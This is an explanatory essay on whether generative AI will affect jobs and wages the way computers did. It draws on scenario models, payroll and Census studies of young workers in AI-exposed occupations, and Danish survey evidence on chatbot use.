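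Technology can also create market power. A retailer whose private logistics system cuts its costs by 10% can lower its prices by 3%, win customers and keep the rest of the savings as a higher markup. Its profits then come from both better technology and a lack of rivals that can match it, so a study that attributes them entirely to one cause will be partly wrong.

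## Whether AI should be expected to follow the same pattern

The computers of the 1990s and 2000s could do only what a programmer had spelled out, which is why they took over bookkeeping but not legal argument. That limit determined which workers lost tasks and which became more valuable. AI has largely removed it, but many of the earlier findings don't depend on it. For example, employment still depends partly on how customers respond to lower prices, and firms still need time to reorganise.

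### The end of the rule-based limit

In their 2003 article on routine tasks, Autor and colleagues wrote, "At present, the need for explicit programmed instructions appears a binding constraint." Very few programs could then solve a new problem or form a persuasive argument. Language programs failed on idioms, metaphors and bad grammar, and speech recognition could handle short phrases but hardly conversation. A footnote described neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, as a technology under development that had played little part in the computer revolution.

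AI systems now do much of what the article called nonroutine. They hold long conversations, write working software and prove new theorems. They also drive through city traffic, which was one of the article's main examples. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, March 2026) reported that weekly rides had grown tenfold in under two years. The effect on employment is still small. If a human driver completes 100 rides a week, half a million rides are the work of 5,000 drivers.

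Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, attribute the change to how machines learn. An older program for diagnosing illness might weigh only the ten variables its designers had chosen, while a modern system can find an eleventh that matters in the data, even if no doctor could have named it. Autor, who helped distinguish routine from nonroutine work in 2003, now writes with Thompson that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", the problem that people know more than they can explain.

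The workers most affected are therefore different. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides American workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work, 62% of employment) and all others. Its measure of AI exposure, based on what people do with Anthropic's model Claude, averages 22% of working time in cognitive occupations and 1% in the rest. An economist who used the 2003 categories to predict AI's effects would look mainly at clerks and machine operators and would miss software engineers. The prediction that middle-wage jobs will shrink while high- and low-wage jobs grow may not hold for AI either, because it depended on routine tasks being concentrated in middle-wage jobs.

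### Why jobs might change slowly again

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five or perhaps ten years. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, and radiologists are in short supply. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that such forecasts confuse a task with a job. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report.

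Combining several tasks in one job does not by itself protect employment. Suppose reading scans takes 40% of radiologists' time and AI does all of it. Hospitals could then handle the same number of patients with 40% fewer radiologists, or would need two-thirds more patients to keep all their existing radiologists busy. The shortage of radiologists is partly luck, because an ageing population has raised demand for scans. Still, radiology shows that a machine can become very good at an occupation's best-known task without the occupation shrinking, as happened for decades with bank tellers.

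People who expect continuity also point to a long record of failed predictions. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. His forecast is weak evidence about AI because those machines never arrived, so their effect on employment could not be observed. Hinton's failed prediction is more informative because the technology did arrive.

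New kinds of work are the other main reason to expect continuity. Autor and Thompson reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the idea that there is only so much new expertise for people to master. American statistical agencies, for example, did not recognise data science as an occupation before 2018. Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

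Firms' own habits may also slow the change. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that large companies have to reorganise their data before AI can make much difference, and that this is expensive (reported in Zhao 2026, *Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to the AI future*, in Chinese). The need to reorganise closely resembles what happened with computers and electric motors.

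Even if AI follows the old pattern, many workers could do badly for a long time. Autor and Thompson note that factories quickly displaced handloom weavers after 1815, and that working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising. New work may not help the workers AI displaces, since a radiologist whose skill loses its value probably won't become an AI researcher.

### Whether AI will make expertise cheaper

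Computers mostly raised the relative pay of people with more education. AI could do the opposite if it lets less qualified people do work that once took years of training. In Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, described earlier, the result depends on whether a machine takes over an occupation's hard tasks or its easy ones.

Code-writing software takes over the routine parts of a senior engineer's job and leaves more time for design, so senior engineers' pay should rise. For junior engineers, it takes over the expert part of the job, which was writing working code. Autor and Thompson expect beginners' pay to fall, though more people might enter the field if they only need to know what they want to build. Firms would then have to find another way to train senior engineers, perhaps through something like a medical residency.

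Medicine could change in a similar way. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners could take on work that only doctors do now, and might earn more. Doctors' pay might fall, and rural patients might get better care. Much of this depends on the law, which often bars nurse practitioners from these tasks. Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to resist any change.

Taxi driving has already gone through a similar change. Navigation software made knowledge of a city's streets less valuable, and ride-hailing apps made it easy to become a driver. According to lecture slides by Autor and Thompson, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew about two and a half times between 2000 and 2018, while their pay grew more slowly than other workers'. The apps also attracted new customers, so the reduced need for street knowledge can't explain all of the growth. Driverless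 cars could now automate the driving itself.

A narrower wage gap makes people at the bottom better off only if they earn more, not if people at the top just earn less. AI's help for beginners may also be temporary. In customer service, AI tools have helped new staff reach a high standard sooner. But in chess and Go, teams of a person and a computer beat computers alone for only a short time, and Autor and Thompson suspect that the same may happen in customer service.

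McCrory expects inequality to widen instead, because the people who use AI at work are mostly highly paid and highly skilled. His evidence describes early users, and early computer users were also unusually well paid. The evidence does not show what will happen once nurses and clerks use AI as much as programmers do. AI helps beginners most in some trials, but for now I would not infer from this that wage gaps will narrow.

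### If machines also do the new work

New tasks offset automation in the past because machines could not do them. In the task models, an employer gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. When firms first wanted web pages in the 1990s, people designed them because nobody could write down rules for a computer to follow. An AI system that learns from examples might take over a new task within months, or do it from the start. If so, new tasks could keep appearing without creating many jobs.

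In the 2003 model, the price of computing caps wages only for routine work. If machines can do nonroutine work too, the price of computing also caps wages for that work. A lawyer could not keep charging $200 for a contract if a machine produced an equally good one for $5.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people. Average wages still rise, because pay gains in other occupations outweigh the losses of cognitive workers. When machines make one part of production very cheap, the parts that still need people limit output, so pay for that work rises. Human labour as a whole would lose its value only if machines could also do nearly all physical work cheaply.

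Autor and Thompson take seriously the possibility that labour will stop being scarce. About 60% of the value that rich economies produce goes to workers, and if labour were not scarce, most people would have nothing to sell. They worry that democracy might not survive if most citizens were seen as claimants instead of contributors, and that a steep fall in workers' share could cause a political crisis while most people still had jobs. Their proposals include giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth.

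### Bargaining power under any technology

Bivens and Zipperer argue that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position. On this view, who decides how to use AI matters more than what it can do. If software saves a nurse an hour a day by writing up her notes, the hospital could give her more patients, a shorter shift or higher pay. The pay growth of the late 1990s fits this view.

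This argument is strongest when AI does part of a job and the employer still needs the worker. It gets weaker as machines can do more. A union of claims clerks can put pressure on an insurer by striking only if the insurer cannot process claims without them. Voters could still share the gains through taxes or public ownership, but that would rely on political power rather than power in the labour market.

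### Turning the arguments into numbers

Economists who build a model have to state how large they expect each effect to be. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would take over by the average cost saving on them. He assumed that AI would do just under 5% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14%, which would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7%. The multiplication is a sound approximation when the changes are small. But his estimates of what AI could do and how much it saved were based on the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, and are out of date.

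Korinek and colleagues use the same kind of calculation with inputs for 2030:

productivity gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain on each

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the work on those tasks, and the gain on each task is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57% more output for the same cost. The result is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more because investors also add capital.

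A second approximation gives most of the change in the labour share:

percentage fall in labour share ≈ share of all tasks done with AI × share of that work automated × (1 − new human tasks per automated task)

AI does 12% of all tasks in the substantial scenario. It does three-quarters of that work without a person, and one new human task appears for every four that it automates. The labour share therefore falls by about 7% (0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75), from 60% of income to about 56%. This four-year fall is nearly as large as the United States had in the four decades after 1980.

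The table gives the main inputs and results for the start of 2030. Changes in GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated, not assisted | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
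| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme one, total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the additional income. The economists call these scenarios, not forecasts, and attach no probabilities to them. Anthropic, which sells AI, published the model. Korinek sits on the company's economic advisory council, according to Sablik, who interviewed him for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

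### What the projections disagree about

New work makes a large difference to the result. The modest scenario assumes one new human task for every two that AI automates, close to the rate in Acemoglu and Restrepo's accounts since 1987. If the extreme scenario used that rate, the second approximation would put the labour share at about 52% instead of 44%. Nobody has yet measured this rate for AI, but it was never zero in those accounts.

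The effect on wages also depends on which tasks AI can do. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations and leave out advances in robotics. Their other group, whose wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario, includes transport workers, although driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in about ten American cities. If machines quickly learned to do physical work, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and wages in that group would rise less.

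How demand will respond to AI is harder to settle. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so a task that AI makes cheaper needs fewer workers. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that demand is elastic for every occupation, so an occupation does not lose jobs because productivity outgrows demand. Both elasticities are assumed, and the history of textiles and steel suggests that the right values change over time.

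A higher elasticity alone would not reverse the fall in cognitive employment in these scenarios. Employment would still fall at an elasticity of 1.5 under Korinek and colleagues' formula, because most of the decline comes from tasks that AI takes over completely. But their model treats cognitive work as one large group and leaves out how tasks are bundled into occupations, so it can't represent a case like the bank tellers. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed the model questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. Others thought that the modest scenario understates effects already visible, or that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up research.

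Whether AI raises or lowers average wages can depend on how much the supply of capital responds to its price. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of using capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply grew by only 1%, average wages in the extreme scenario would end up 9.2% below their path without AI instead of 9.7% above it, because data centres and chips would be scarce and their owners would collect more of the gains.

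The model also assumes competitive markets, so it cannot be used to test the case for bargaining power. When wages in cognitive occupations adjust more slowly, they fall less, but unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario rises from 17.9% to as much as 24.0%. In Bivens and Zipperer's account, higher pay need not reduce employment.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, economists expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but output and labour force participation to stay close to their historical trends. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could do years of research in days. Even in that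 scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall only from about 61.9% to 59.3%, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*.

The economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so their forecasts predate much of this year's progress. It is too early to tell whether their view of the economy was also wrong. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

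## How the labour market since ChatGPT compares with the computer era

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, introducing most people to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. American employment has kept growing since then. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). The clearest changes so far concern young people looking for work in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, and economists disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

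### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has studied whether the mix of American occupations is changing faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived. It uses the Current Population Survey and an index of dissimilarity:

index = ½ × Σ_i |share of workers in occupation i now − share at the start|

Suppose a town's workers are 50% clerks, 30% nurses and 20% programmers, and later 45%, 35% and 20%. The differences add up to 10 points. Half of that, 5%, is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

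The Yale researchers summarised their first results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. The mix of jobs changed marginally faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change had begun before the release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure (an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up) stayed steady. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

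Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that Yale's tracker still shows little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, and that a follow-up study found the same after adjusting for other differences between occupations. Yale's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

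The historical comparison depends on when each period starts. ChatGPT has a release date, but computers spread gradually over many years.

The index also measures only changes in each occupation's share of jobs. Many secretaries kept their job title when computers took over their typing, so that change would not have affected the index. The index would also stay the same if every occupation lost a tenth of its jobs, because the shares would not change. Changes in small groups hardly affect it. In the payroll data described below, people aged 22 to 25 hold about 7.4% of jobs, and about 57% of them work in the more exposed occupations. If AI reduced employment among those exposed young workers by 19%, the loss would be about 0.8% of all jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.19), which would be hard to spot in an index that moves for many other reasons.

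### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers was stable, and pay had changed little.

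Their August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers up to June 2026. It replaces the 16% figure with a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

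The next table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. The figures are in percentage points, before and after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
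| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the figures for the youngest group are distinguishable from chance, and the adjusted one only barely.

Employers hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young workers left fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay showed little difference by age or exposure, though the data exclude bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

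Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, with no such pattern in occupations where they mainly work alongside it. This difference is better evidence for AI as a cause than the overall gap, because most rival explanations do not predict it.

### Objections to the payroll study

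Interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, and adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap for the youngest workers at 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. The sensitivity measure, however, dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not suit office work.

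Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back in 2022 and 2023. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

The relative decline in exposed occupations also started well before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It peaked in mid-2020 and then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019. A simple return to normal should have stopped at that level, so it probably doesn't explain the whole decline, but other lasting changes that began in the pandemic might.

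Remote work is one such change. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that it could explain the fall in junior hiring in exposed occupations. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their payroll data for the same measure of remote work, a gap of 15.2 points remained.

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, an estimate without the adjustment wrongly counts that harm as an effect of AI.

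ADP's clients also may not be representative of the country. In the American Community Survey, the gap for the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll sample. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21.3 and 23.1 points) but very different ones in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

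The three economists present their findings as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They report that comparisons within firms, the source of the earlier 16% figure, became more sensitive to their analytical choices after they improved their data. The decline in young people's office employment looks real, but the 19% should not be applied to the whole country or attributed entirely to AI.

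### Official records, graduates and job advertisements

Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares combinations of industry and state using records that link workers to employers. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped suddenly. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. The payroll result is therefore unlikely to be specific to ADP's clients. But Tucker also found signs of earlier changes around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

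Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that new graduates with the most exposed degrees were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates taking work in lower-paying sectors.

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates when they compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. The two results can both be true, because a graduate who hoped to become an analyst but takes a job in a shop earns less without being unemployed. The survey that Fairlie and Wu used also has few people in such narrow groups, so it could miss a modest effect. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*,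 likewise report that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI exposure does not appear to have caused the weak job market for young graduates. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years but was higher as recently as 2017.

Job advertisements show that employers are changing the tasks within jobs as well as the number of workers they seek. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million American advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to estimate each job's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could speed up. Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from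 employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs. Another 39.5% came from changes to the tasks in similar jobs. For example, an employer might seek a copywriter who does less drafting and spends more time with clients. The rest came from the two changes together.

A study that gives each occupation a fixed AI exposure score would miss changes in the occupation's tasks, just as computer-era studies that used fixed scores from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles missed changes within occupations. But Wang and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by AI, so their figures break a decline into parts without showing that AI caused it.

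There is less evidence on pay. Fortune (2026) reports that a February 2026 paper by J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that AI was reducing entry-level hiring while raising experienced workers' wages in the same exposed occupations. But in the payroll data, base pay for people who stayed with the same employer grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs.

Federal Reserve staff reviewed the American evidence, mostly up to June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". They accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think that most of the transition is still to come. A more sceptical review published by Brookings describes the evidence as inconclusive and any claim that AI has harmed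 particular groups as premature.

### Danish workers who use AI and those who don't

Most of these studies measure which jobs AI could affect but not who uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 about their use of AI. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT arrived.

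Using a chatbot made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users in workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks because of it, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere.

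Denmark had the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI as the United States, but Danish firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young people's jobs more than other firms. This seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline, but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison would miss any effect of AI on firms that had not adopted it. Such a firm might hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it is losing business to a rival that uses AI.

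An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the opposite. Junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI relative to those that did not, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The study inferred adoption from job advertisements, so it may have missed firms whose staff simply use chatbots. The Danish survey measured use much better, but its records stop at the end of 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own.

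### Differences and similarities with computers

Computers replaced people mostly in routine clerical and factory work. AI exposure is highest in finance, professional services and information, and lowest in hotels and restaurants, retail and transport, according to Wang and colleagues. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. But some people are exposed to both technologies. Bookkeeping clerks, file clerks and bank tellers all have fairly high AI exposure.

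In both periods, the labour market adjusted largely through fewer people starting in the affected jobs. France's routine jobs shrank after 1993 partly because fewer newcomers took them, and American employers now hire fewer young people for AI-exposed work. Older workers have fared differently so far. Kogan and colleagues found that new technology reduced the earnings of many experienced workers between 1978 and 2016, whereas the payroll data show no comparable loss of employment among experienced workers since 2022. However, Kogan and colleagues measured earnings losses over five years or more, so similar losses could still appear.

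AI also seems to help less skilled users more than computers did. Computers probably raised demand for graduates, while in several experiments chatbots have most helped people with less expertise. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to change occupation, especially into IT support and clerical work, which require no formal qualifications. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew by 12 percentage points more than those of other employed workers, but these users were too few to affect the average, and they may have been unusually ambitious.

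Employers hire fewer beginners even though the tool helps beginners most, perhaps because a tool that lets a beginner write a good report also lets an experienced colleague write it in a few minutes without a beginner. The payroll study fits this explanation. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on practice. The pattern for young people is no longer clear after adjusting for education.

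AI has spread much faster than computers did. In the table, the computer figures come from the Census Bureau, and the AI figures come from two surveys reported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

| Technology | Date | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1984, three years after the IBM PC | 24.6% of employed adults |
| Computer | 1993, twelve years after | 45.8% of employed adults |
| Generative AI | Late 2024, two years after ChatGPT | 23% of employed adults weekly, 9% daily |
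| Generative AI | Mid-2025, two and a half years after | 46% of adults surveyed |

The surveys asked different people different questions, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) also finds that AI has spread faster than personal computers and the internet did at comparable stages. One reason is that people could use chatbots on computers they already had. But using a chatbot now and then is a much smaller change than putting a computer on every desk. Some recent surveys even show a fall in use at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

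### What small early effects can show

Computers took one to two decades to show up clearly in some of the data. American productivity growth, for example, picked up only around 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC went on sale. In their study of AI chatbots in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found many firms investing in training and new ways of working, but no effect yet on pay or hours. They compare their results to Solow's remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

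Even large changes in the labour market look small at first. The share of Americans in middle-wage jobs fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1979 and 2007. At that pace, the share would have fallen by about 1.6 points in the first four years, and an economist looking for the decline in 1983 would have had to separate it from the effects of two recessions.

Early use of AI may also be a poor guide to later use. Brookings reports that about half of Claude chatbot use involved people working with the AI, while businesses that connected their own software to the model used it for automation in 77% of tasks. If firms move from giving staff chatbots to redesigning whole processes, they may need fewer people for the same work.

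Existing trends can also be mistaken for effects of AI. The share of American income that goes to capital was rising long before generative AI, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab classes its rise as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation. The lab sees no break in the growth of total factor productivity.

The delay should be shorter for AI, which has spread faster than computers and needs less new equipment. If hiring of young people in exposed occupations recovered while firms' use of AI kept growing, that would be evidence against AI as the cause of the recent decline. If the decline spread to workers in their thirties, especially in firms that had automated the most, the evidence that AI caused it would be much stronger.
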